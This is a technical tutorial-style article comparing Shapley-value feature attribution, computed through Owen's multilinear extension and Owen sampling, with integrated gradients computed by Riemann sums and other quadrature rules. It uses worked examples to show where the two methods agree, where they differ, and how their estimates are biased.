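# Estimating Shapley attributions by multilinear (Owen) sampling and integrated gradients by Riemann sums

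## The Shapley value and integrated gradients as integrals

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. A model $F$ takes $n$ features, such as pixel intensities or the fields of a loan application, and returns a single number, such as a price or a class score. An attribution method assigns each feature a number that measures how much it contributed to the output on a particular input $x$. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$ to compare with $x$. The baseline is a reference input whose values stand in for absent features, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that most of these methods divide up the difference $F(x) - F(x')$.

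Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way of sharing a group's gains among its members. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed integrated gradients for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The Shapley value averages over subsets of features and integrated gradients accumulates derivatives along a line, but both equal an integral over the interval from 0 to 1. Practitioners can rarely evaluate either integral exactly, so they approximate the Shapley integral with random subsets and the gradient integral with a finite number of steps, which introduces error in both cases.

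### From a model to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset of them. A model is not yet a game. To make it one, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, somebody has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. The simplest decision uses the baseline. For a coalition $S$, that is, a subset of the features, let

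$$v(S) = F(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}),$$

so that the features in $S$ take their values from $x$ and all the others keep their values from $x'$. The full coalition then has the value $v(N) = F(x)$ and the empty one $v(\emptyset) = F(x')$, and a single forward pass of the model gives $v(S)$ exactly for any coalition in between.

An alternative to the baseline game averages the model's output over the data distribution, conditional on the features that are present. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this version can give a large attribution to a feature the model never uses, because that feature is correlated with one it does use. The baseline game avoids this, but its attributions depend on the choice of $x'$. Some users prefer to average over many baselines drawn from the data. This needs no new theory, since the result is the average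 of the single-baseline Shapley values.

The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of these:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The weight on $S$ is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ join before $i$ when all $n$ features join one at a time in a uniformly random order. This happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders, because the members of $S$ can come in any order among themselves and so can the features that follow $i$. The Shapley value of $i$ is therefore its average marginal contribution when it joins.

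*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with three players. Players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 7, 11 and 14 on their own. The pairs are worth 18 (players 1 and 2), 21 (1 and 3) and 23 (2 and 3), all three together are worth 25, and the empty coalition is worth 0. Player 1 adds 7 when it joins the empty coalition, 7 when it joins player 2 alone, 7 when it joins player 3 alone, and 2 when it joins both. Multiplying these contributions by the weights for $n = 3$, which are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding the results gives $\phi_1 = 16/3$. Players 2 and 3 receive 25/3 and 34/3, so the three shares add up to 25.

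Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable players receive equal shares, a player who never changes a coalition's value receives nothing, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. This uniqueness holds for a given $v$ but doesn't help in choosing $v$, so Sundararajan and Najmi object to using it as a blanket justification. The Shapley value is also hard to compute, because the sum runs over all $2^{n-1}$ coalitions without $i$, which is more than 500 million with 30 features.

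### The multilinear extension and the diagonal formula

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended $v$ from subsets to probabilities. Let each feature $j$ enter a random coalition independently with its own probability $p_j$. The expected value of $v$ over such coalitions is

$$V(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \Bigl(\prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j)\Bigr)\, v(S).$$

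This function on the unit cube is the multilinear extension of the game. At a corner of the cube, every probability is 0 or 1, so the coalition is fixed and $V$ equals $v$. Between the corners, $V$ is linear in each coordinate separately, though not in all of them jointly.

The linearity makes its derivatives easy to read. Write $R$ for the random coalition of all features other than $i$. Feature $i$ joins $R$ with probability $p_i$, so

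$$V = p_i\, \mathbb{E}\bigl(v(R \cup \{i\})\bigr) + (1 - p_i)\, \mathbb{E}\bigl(v(R)\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial p_i} = \mathbb{E}\bigl(v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\bigr).$$

The partial derivative is the expected marginal contribution of $i$. Now give every feature the same inclusion probability $q$, which means moving along the main diagonal of the cube from $(0, \dots, 0)$ to $(1, \dots, 1)$. A particular coalition $S$ of the other $n-1$ features then occurs with probability $q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-1-|S|}$, and the derivative becomes

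$$e_i(q) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-1-|S|}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

Owen's diagonal formula states that the Shapley value is the integral of this function:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 e_i(q)\, dq.$$

To prove it, integrate the sum term by term. Each term needs the beta integral $B(a,b) = \int_0^1 q^a (1-q)^b\, dq$ for whole numbers $a$ and $b$. Integration by parts gives $B(a,b) = \frac{b}{a+1} B(a+1, b-1)$, and after $b$ such steps only $B(a+b, 0) = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$ remains. Multiplying the factors together yields

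$$\int_0^1 q^a (1-q)^b\, dq = \frac{a!\; b!}{(a+b+1)!}.$$

With $a = |S|$ and $b = n - 1 - |S|$ the right-hand side is $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$, the Shapley weight of $S$.

To see why a uniform distribution of $q$ gives the Shapley value, suppose each feature arrives at an independent random time, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If feature $i$ arrives at time $q$, each of the others has arrived before it with probability $q$, independently of the rest. Feature $i$ therefore joins a random coalition that includes each other feature with probability $q$, and averaging over the arrival time of $i$ is the same as integrating over $q$.

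At a fixed $q$, the number of features in the coalition clusters around $q(n-1)$. When $q$ is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, every size from 0 to $n-1$ has the same probability, $1/n$, because there are $\binom{n-1}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$, each with weight $s!\,(n-1-s)!/n!$. Keeping $q$ at one half weights all coalitions equally and gives the Banzhaf value, another measure of a player's influence, which *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (2026) describes alongside the Shapley value. Banzhaf values need not add up to the total. For the three players above they are 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75, which sum to 26.25, while the total is 25.

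In the three-player game the formula takes one line. Player 1 has

$$e_1(q) = 7(1-q)^2 + 14\,q(1-q) + 2q^2 = 7 - 5q^2,$$

whose integral is $7 - 5/3 = 16/3$, as before. The example also shows something general: $e_i$ is always a polynomial in $q$, of degree at most $n-1$, whatever the model looks like. A neural network with sharp corners and a decision tree with jumps both produce a perfectly smooth $e_i$.

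The formula does not make the exact calculation fast. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) points out that $e_i(q)$ at a single $q$ is still a sum over exponentially many coalitions. The formula's advantage is that $e_i(q)$ is an expectation, which can be estimated from a modest number of random coalitions. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) builds an algorithm on this and names it Owen sampling. (The paper numbers features from 0 to $n$, so the factorials in its weights are one step higher than those above.) The name is easily confused with the Owen value, Owen's separate solution concept for games whose players come in predefined groups.

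### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients starts from $F$ itself and needs no coalitions. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$ for $t$ from 0 to 1, and integrates the gradient of the model on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\, dt.$$

The integral is the average slope of $F$ in the direction of feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the total change in feature $i$.

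Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path because a single gradient at $x$, though it takes less computation, can miss a feature's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-feature network, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At the input $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so the gradient alone would attribute nothing to the only feature. On the line from 0 to 2 the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients returns $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in $F$.

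A single gradient can also attribute too much. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm whose spending on an imported good is the product of the amount, the foreign price and the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the partial derivative at the end point gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Integrating the same derivatives along the straight line gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

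Sundararajan and colleagues identify integrated gradients with the Aumann–Shapley method, a rule from 1970s economics for sharing the cost of a project among participants with continuous demands.

### Completeness and the common form

Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Game theorists call it efficiency, and often set $v(\emptyset) = 0$, in which case the sum is just $v(N)$. Both methods have the property, and for the same reason. By the chain rule, the partial derivatives along a line add up to the total derivative along that line, and the fundamental theorem of calculus does the rest:

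$$\sum_i \phi_i = \int_0^1 \sum_i e_i(q)\, dq = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dq} V(q, \dots, q)\, dq = v(N) - v(\emptyset) = F(x) - F(x'),$$

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\, dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt} F(\gamma(t))\, dt = F(x) - F(x').$$

The identity for the Shapley value needs no assumption about $F$, since $V$ is a polynomial. The identity for integrated gradients needs $F$ to be absolutely continuous along the line and to have a gradient at almost every point on it. Networks built from ReLU units usually meet this condition, but some lines violate it. For $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along the kink, so the gradient exists nowhere on it.

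Sun and Sundararajan prove completeness for every smooth path from one end point to the other, not only the straight line, so many different attributions of the same output are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because, they argue, it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two features that play the same role in the model and have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

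The two proofs look alike because the two methods have the same form. To see this, put $F$ on the unit cube as well, with $\tilde F(p) = F\bigl(x'_1 + p_1(x_1 - x'_1), \dots, x'_n + p_n(x_n - x'_n)\bigr)$. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is now part of the derivative, and

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial V}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \tilde F}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt.$$

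The Shapley value is the integral, along the diagonal of the cube, of a partial derivative of the multilinear extension $V$. Integrated gradients uses the same integral with the model $\tilde F$ in place of $V$. The two functions agree at all $2^n$ corners of the cube. Inside the cube, $V$ is a weighted average of the corner values, while $\tilde F$ is the model's output at that point, so the two integrals can differ.

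The two integrals also differ in what they require of the model. The Shapley integral uses only outputs at the corners, on hybrids of $x$ and $x'$, so it works for any model that returns a number. Integrated gradients needs derivatives, which rules out tree ensembles, but one forward and one backward pass give the exact integrand at a given $t$ for all $n$ features. No comparably fast calculation exists for $e_i(q)$. Both methods therefore have error from approximating the integral, but Shapley estimates also have noise in the integrand.

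### Bias, variance and quadrature rules

The bias of an estimate $\hat\phi_i$ computed from random draws is $\mathbb{E}(\hat\phi_i) - \phi_i$, the error that remains after averaging over infinitely many repetitions. Its variance is the expected squared distance of $\hat\phi_i$ from its own mean. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The average of $\tau$ independent draws of a quantity is an unbiased estimate of that quantity's mean, and its variance is the variance of one draw divided by $\tau$. More draws reduce the variance, but they cannot remove a bias that comes from drawing at the wrong values of $q$.

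A quadrature rule replaces an integral by a weighted sum of the integrand at finitely many points. If the integrand values are exact, the rule gives the same result on every run, so it has no variance and all its error is discretisation error. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal parts. The four relevant rules for an integrand $g$ on this interval, and their errors when $g$ is smooth, are as follows.

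| Rule | Points and weights | Estimate minus true integral |
|---|---|---|
| Right Riemann | $j/m$ for $j = 1, \dots, m$, each with weight $1/m$ | about $\dfrac{g(1) - g(0)}{2m}$ |
| Midpoint | $(j - \tfrac12)/m$ for $j = 1, \dots, m$, each with weight $1/m$ | about $-\dfrac{g'(1) - g'(0)}{24m^2}$ |
| Trapezoid | $j/m$ for $j = 0, \dots, m$, with weight $1/m$, halved at both ends | about $\dfrac{g'(1) - g'(0)}{12m^2}$ |
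| Gauss–Legendre, $k$ points | zeros of the $k$-th Legendre polynomial, moved to the interval from 0 to 1, with matching weights | $-\dfrac{(k!)^4}{(2k+1)\,((2k)!)^3}\; g^{(2k)}(\xi)$ for some $\xi$ between 0 and 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues give the right Riemann sum for integrated gradients, which evaluates $g$ at the right edge of each subinterval. It overestimates the integral wherever $g$ rises, and its error shrinks only in proportion to $1/m$. The midpoint rule evaluates $g$ at the centre of each subinterval, so the excess on one side cancels the shortfall on the other to first order. Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/m^2$, so doubling $m$ divides the error by about four. The trapezoid rule has an error of the same order, but roughly twice as large and with the opposite sign. The trapezoid rule differs from the right Riemann sum by exactly $(g(1)-g(0))/(2m)$, so one additional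 evaluation, at 0, removes the leading error of the right Riemann sum.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses unequally spaced points. With $k$ points, it is exact for every polynomial $g$ of degree up to $2k-1$. Dividing $g$ by the Legendre polynomial $P_k$ gives $g = P_k u + r$, where $u$ and $r$ have degree at most $k-1$. Since $P_k$ is orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree, $P_k u$ integrates to zero, so $g$ and $r$ have the same integral. The $k$ points are zeros of $P_k$, so the rule also gives the same sum for $g$ and $r$. The weights make the rule exact for polynomials of degree at most $k-1$, including $r$, so it is exact for $g$. It is not exact for every polynomial of degree $2k$, because $P_k^2$ has a positive integral but is zero at all $k$ points.

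Since $e_i$ has degree at most $n-1$, Gauss–Legendre with at least $n/2$ points would integrate it exactly if exact values of $e_i$ were available. There is no such guarantee for the integrand of integrated gradients. The orders in the table assume that $g$ is smooth, but the gradient of a ReLU network is discontinuous.

### A ten-feature product

We can check every estimator against a known answer with a small example. Let $F(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10}$, with the baseline $x'$ all zeros and the input $x$ all ones. Then $F(x') = 0$ and $F(x) = 1$.

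In the game, $v(S)$ is 1 for the full coalition and 0 for every other, because a single feature left at its baseline makes the product zero. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ is therefore 1 for the coalition of all nine other features and 0 for the other 511 coalitions. The Shapley weight of the nine-feature coalition is $9!\,0!/10! = 1/10$, so $\phi_i = 0.1$. In the diagonal formula, all nine other features are present with probability $q^9$, so $e_i(q) = q^9$ and $\phi_i = \int_0^1 q^9\, dq = 0.1$, the same value.

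For integrated gradients, the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_i$ is the product of the other nine features, which is $t^9$ at the point $(t, \dots, t)$. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 1, and the integral is again 0.1. In both methods, all ten attributions are equal and sum to 1, as completeness requires.

Both methods thus integrate the same function, $t^9$, and any difference between their estimates comes from how each one approximates the integral. The function is a useful test because its area is concentrated near $t = 1$. It is below 0.002 at $t = 0.5$ and only about 0.39 at $t = 0.9$, and half of its area lies to the right of $t = 0.933$. A rule with equally spaced points gets most of its estimate from the few points near 1, while five-point Gauss–Legendre quadrature is exact for polynomials up to degree nine, so it gives 0.1 without error.

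## When the two integrals agree and when they differ

For the ten-feature product, the Shapley value and integrated gradients are equal because both integrate $t^9$. For other models, the two integrals can differ. An unbiased Shapley estimate converges to $\phi_i$ as the number of coalitions grows, and a Riemann sum on a smooth model converges to $\mathrm{IG}_i$ as the number of steps grows. When $\phi_i \neq \mathrm{IG}_i$, more computation will not make the estimates agree.

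### Functions on which they agree

Suppose $F$ is itself multilinear, that is, linear in each feature separately, on the box between $x'$ and $x$. Then $\tilde F$ is multilinear on the unit cube, and linearity in the first coordinate means

$$\tilde F(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n) = p_1 \tilde F(1, p_2, \dots, p_n) + (1 - p_1)\, \tilde F(0, p_2, \dots, p_n).$$

Applying the same step to the other coordinates turns $\tilde F(p)$ into a weighted average of its $2^n$ corner values, in which the corner for coalition $S$ has weight $\prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j)$. These are the weights in the multilinear extension, and the corner values are $v(S)$, so $\tilde F = V$ throughout the cube and the two integrals are equal. The firm's spending on imports was a product of three variables, so its straight-line attributions are also Shapley values.

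The methods also agree on sums of one-feature functions, $F(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. Adding feature $i$ to any coalition changes the value by $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$, so this is its Shapley value. Along the line, the partial derivative with respect to $x_i$ involves only $f_i$, and integrating it from $x'_i$ to $x_i$ gives the same difference by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The attributions are equal even though $\tilde F$ and $V$ can differ inside the cube.

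Both methods are linear in $F$, so they agree on any sum of a multilinear function and one-feature functions. Every quadratic polynomial has this form, because $x_i x_j$ is multilinear and $x_i^2$ depends on one feature. Every linear model has it too. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) state that the two methods agree on linear models when the baseline is zero.

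Sun and Sundararajan prove the converse, that $F$ must be such a sum if the two methods agree for every choice of baseline and input. For a single baseline and input, they can agree on other functions too. For example, when $F = x_1^2 x_2^2$, both methods give each feature 1/2 by symmetry if the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1)$. But if the baseline is $(0,1)$ and the input is $(1,2)$, integrated gradients gives 17/6 and 7/6, while the Shapley values are 5/2 and 3/2.

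### How each method divides a monomial

Let $F(x) = x_1^{a_1} x_2^{a_2} \cdots x_n^{a_n}$ with whole-number exponents that add up to $A$, a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. At the point $(t, \dots, t)$ the partial derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $a_i t^{A-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 a_i t^{A-1}\, dt = \frac{a_i}{A}.$$

For the Shapley value, let $k$ be the number of features with a positive exponent. As in the ten-feature product, each of them contributes only when all the others are present, so $e_i(q) = q^{k-1}$ and

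$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 q^{k-1}\, dq = \frac1k.$$

For a monomial, integrated gradients divides the output among the features in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features present. The simplest monomial on which they differ is $F = x_1 x_2^2$.

| Method | Integrand for $x_1$ | Integrand for $x_2$ | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | $t^2$ | $2t^2$ | 1/3 and 2/3 |
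| Shapley value | $q$ | $q$ | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Both pairs sum to exactly 1, so completeness error cannot detect the difference.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) derives the proportional rule for any baseline and input, with each feature measured from its baseline value. In the paper's example, one feature has exponent 100 and the other has exponent 1. Integrated gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of the output and the second 1/101, while the Shapley value gives each half.

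The monomial case also determines the gap for smooth models, provided that the Taylor series of $F$ around the baseline converges in a region containing the box. A Taylor series is a sum of monomials, and both methods handle a sum term by term. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) writes integrated gradients in this form, with each interaction term divided in proportion to the exponents. Let $c_a$ be the value at $x$ of the Taylor term with exponents $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, let $|a|$ be the sum of those exponents and let $k_a$ be the number of features in the term. Subtracting the equal division from the proportional one gives

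$$\mathrm{IG}_i - \phi_i = \sum_{a:\, a_i > 0} c_a \left( \frac{a_i}{|a|} - \frac{1}{k_a} \right).$$

The two integrals agree on terms in a single feature and on terms whose features all have the same exponent. Any difference between them comes from interactions between features with unequal exponents.

Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the formula with $F = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, a zero baseline and the input $(5, 1)$. The four terms of $F$, $x_1^3$, $3x_1^2x_2$, $3x_1x_2^2$ and $x_2^3$, equal 125, 75, 15 and 1. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all of the 125, two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, which makes 180 and leaves 36 for $x_2$. The Shapley value splits each mixed term equally, which gives 170 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$.

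A polynomial model can remove the discretisation error in integrated gradients without making them equal to Shapley values. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a graph neural network in which the only nonlinear operation is squaring. With $L$ such blocks the output is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature with $2^{L-1}$ points computes integrated gradients exactly. For $L = 1$ the model is quadratic, and a single gradient at the midpoint of the line gives the Shapley values of all features. For $L = 2$ two gradients still give integrated gradients exactly, but these need not equal the Shapley values, because the polynomial can contain terms such as $x_1 x_2^2$.

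### Corners and the diagonal

The Shapley value uses only the outputs of $F$ at the corners of the box, so changing $F$ elsewhere, such as by making a curve steeper or adding a peak in the middle, doesn't change any Shapley value. For example, $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1 x_2^2$ have the same values at all four corners of the unit square, so they have the same Shapley values. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), also by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, therefore classes the Shapley value as a "binary features method".

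Integrated gradients depends on $F$ only in an arbitrarily narrow region around the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi's other example, $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the input $(5, 1)$, illustrates what this can leave out. On the line between them $x_2$ is always the smaller feature, so $F$ equals $x_2$ there, and integrated gradients gives $x_1$ nothing and $x_2$ the whole change of 1. Yet setting $x_1$ back to its baseline would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value includes that corner. Both one-feature coalitions are worth 0, so each feature receives 1/2. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5 for the Shapley value, which do not follow from its own definition.)

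There is a continuous passage from one method to the other, which Sun and Sundararajan and later Sundararajan and Najmi describe. Divide the change in each feature into $r$ equal pieces, treat every piece as a player, and add up the Shapley values of the pieces that belong to the same feature. For $x_1 x_2^2$, with a zero baseline and an input of ones, a piece of $x_1$ that joins after $b$ pieces of $x_2$ adds $\frac1r (b/r)^2$. In a random order $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $r$, so the mean of $b^2$ is $r(2r+1)/6$. Since $x_1$ has $r$ pieces, its total share is

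$$r \cdot \frac1r \cdot \frac{r(2r+1)}{6r^2} = \frac13 + \frac{1}{6r}.$$

With $r = 1$ piece per feature, the share is the Shapley value, 1/2. It falls to 5/12 with two pieces and approaches the integrated-gradients value, 1/3, as $r$ grows, because random orders of many small pieces stay close to the diagonal. Drawing more coalitions of the original features does not move the share toward 1/3, because $r$ stays at 1.

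### Piecewise-constant models

A decision tree sends an input through a series of threshold tests and returns a constant for each outcome. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it does not exist. Consider the tree

$$F(x) = 1 \text{ if } x_1 > 0.5 \text{ and } x_2 > 0.7, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. Only the full coalition is worth 1, so the Shapley value is 1/2 for each feature. Integrated gradients returns 0 for both at any number of steps, although the output changes by 1. All of that change is a jump at $t = 0.7$, which the integral of the derivative omits. The proof of completeness does not apply here, since $F$ is not absolutely continuous along the line.

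Discrete features are a further obstacle. As Chen and colleagues note, Shapley explanations can accommodate them, but gradient-based methods cannot.

Smoothing the tree restores completeness but does not recover the Shapley value. The smoothed tree is the product of two steep S-shaped curves, one for each threshold. On the diagonal, this product stays near zero when $x_1$ passes 0.5, because $x_2$ is still below its own threshold, and rises only when $x_2$ passes 0.7. As the curves become steeper, integrated gradients therefore approaches 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, while both Shapley values approach 1/2.

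### The case for each method

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods by their axioms. Both satisfy Shapley's four conditions, and neither depends on a feature's units or zero point. For each method, they add one axiom that, together with these properties and some technical conditions, uniquely determines it.

For the Shapley value of the baseline game, the further axiom is demand monotonicity. If $F$ never decreases as feature $i$ rises, then raising $x_i$ with everything else fixed must not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients can violate this. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, it attributes the whole output to the smaller feature. When $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore lowers the integrated gradients attribution of $x_1$ from 0.9 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

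For integrated gradients, the further axiom is proportionality. If $F$ depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the feature values. In the cube example, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, which are in the ratio 5 to 1 like the inputs, while the Shapley values, 170 and 46, are not. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional attributions "a bit more principled". They also argue that integrated gradients uses more realistic inputs. With a black image as the baseline, it evaluates the model on darker versions of the picture, whereas the Shapley value requires pictures in which some pixels are black and the rest are unchanged.

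Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report criticism of the earlier uniqueness proof for integrated gradients, which carried over results from cost sharing, and they prove their own version. Their proof also requires that no feature receive a negative attribution when $F$ never decreases on the way from baseline to input. They concede that proportionality looks more natural for investors who pool money than for the features of a model. They argue more directly from a monomial in which two features have exponents 100 and 1, calling an equal division between them "naive" and a proportional one "equitable". A defender of the Shapley value can reply that setting either feature to its baseline removes the whole output, so the two are equally necessary.

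Ancona and colleagues prefer the Shapley value. The theory behind integrated gradients comes from games with infinitely many players, each of negligible influence, and they doubt that it suits models with a limited number of features, some of which may have a large influence. For models with continuous features, the Shapley value is not the only method that satisfies Shapley's four conditions together with continuity, although they claim it is. The version with two pieces per feature also satisfies all five conditions, but it gives $x_1$ a share of 5/12 in $x_1 x_2^2$, while the Shapley value gives it 1/2.

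The axioms therefore don't settle which method to use, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single method is best. The Shapley value suits a user who wants to know what happens when whole features revert to their baseline values, while integrated gradients suits one who wants to know how the output builds up as all features move together from baseline to input.

### Measured gaps on trained networks

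In an early comparison, Ancona and colleagues measured how far several fast methods, including integrated gradients, fell from Shapley values on three networks. The first network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values, which they did for 100 patients' records at 262,144 network evaluations per record. The second classified DNA sequences of 200 letters, and the third recognised handwritten digits of 784 pixels. For these two, they sampled until the Shapley estimates converged, on 50 inputs per network. Integrated gradients was less accurate on all three networks than their own approximation, which passes averages over coalitions through the network. The paper plots the errors without giving their values, so the precise size of the gap can't be determined from it.

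In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients at 50 steps with Shapley estimates from 300,000 model evaluations, mostly with a zero baseline. Their models are neural operators, networks that learn to solve physical equations, for example by predicting a later state of a fluid from an earlier one. The features are the cells of the input grid, and the explained output is the prediction at one point. The table gives median errors over 30 test inputs, or 10 for the cylinder, with three output points each. The error is relative to the size of the reference attributions, so an attribution of zero everywhere has an error of 1.

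| Physical system | Cells | Correlation with Shapley reference | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation (one-dimensional flow) | 64 | 0.999 | 0.043 |
| Burgers equation | 256 | 0.997 | 0.094 |
| Burgers equation | 1,024 | 0.958 | 0.317 |
| Shallow water (two-dimensional flow) | 64 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| Shallow water | 256 | 0.915 | 0.455 |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 0.898 | 0.529 |
| Air flow around a cylinder | 64 | 0.916 | 0.415 |

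At 64 cells, the two methods nearly agree for the Burgers equation but differ widely for shallow water. Sampling noise in the reference cannot explain the shallow-water gap of 0.731. The estimator behind the reference had an error of 0.416 with 1,024 evaluations. If that error falls with the square root of the number of evaluations, it would be about 0.02 at the 300,000 used for the reference. Too few gradient steps are also an unlikely cause. Stiller and colleagues measured how well each method's attributions predict the model's output on random coalitions, and for shallow water integrated gradients did worse than their trained Shapley estimator at every number of steps tested. The reference is less accurate at 1,024 cells, where the same calculation for the Burgers equation gives noise of roughly 0.1, which may account for part of the error of 0.317.

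Stiller and colleagues attribute the close matches to games that are nearly additive, meaning that each cell contributes about the same amount to every coalition. Consistent with this, the best additive attribution accounted for 96% of the weighted variation in coalition values for the Burgers equation at 64 cells, but only 57% for shallow water at the same size. A game can be nearly additive at the corners without the two integrals agreeing, because integrated gradients depends on the model's behaviour along the diagonal.

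They repeated the comparison with a thresholded output: 1 when the prediction is closer to its value at the input than to its value at the baseline, and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients returned zero for every cell, so its relative error was 1 in every setting. On shallow water at 64 cells, two coalition-based estimators with 1,024 evaluations each still reached correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 with the Shapley reference.

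## Owen sampling and the bias of its grid

Owen sampling is one of the coalition-based estimators that still work on a thresholded prediction. It approximates the diagonal formula $\phi_i = \int_0^1 e_i(q)\,dq$ by first estimating $e_i(q)$ from random coalitions at each of $Q$ values of $q$, then averaging the estimates over $q$. The averaging introduces an error that drawing more coalitions does not remove.

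### The two loops

Okhrati and Lipani's algorithm takes the model, the input and two whole numbers, $Q$ and $M$. It sets absent features to zero, but works the same way with any other baseline.

1. Set the estimate $\hat\phi_i$ of every feature to 0.
2. Take the next value of $q$ from an evenly spaced grid that runs from 0 to 1.
3. Draw a coalition by including each feature independently with probability $q$.
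4. For every feature $i$, remove $i$ from the coalition if it is there, compute its marginal contribution to what remains, and add the result to $\hat\phi_i$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $M$ coalitions for this $q$, then return to step 2.
6. After the last value of $q$, divide every $\hat\phi_i$ by $QM$.

Write $R_{k,m}$ for the $m$-th coalition drawn at the $k$-th grid value, with feature $i$ removed. The estimate is then

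$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{QM} \sum_{k=0}^{Q-1} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl( v(R_{k,m} \cup \{i\}) - v(R_{k,m}) \bigr).$$

The pseudocode that Okhrati and Lipani printed differs from this in two places. Their step 4 adds the value of feature $i$ to the sampled input without first removing $i$ from the coalition. If the addition is read literally, a feature that was already present enters the model at twice its value. If it is read as a union of sets, the marginal contribution is zero whenever $i$ was already present, and the estimate approaches $\int_0^1 (1-q)\,e_i(q)\,dq$, which is half the Shapley value when $e_i$ is constant. They clearly meant to exclude $i$, since their definition of $e_i(q)$ draws the coalition from the other features.

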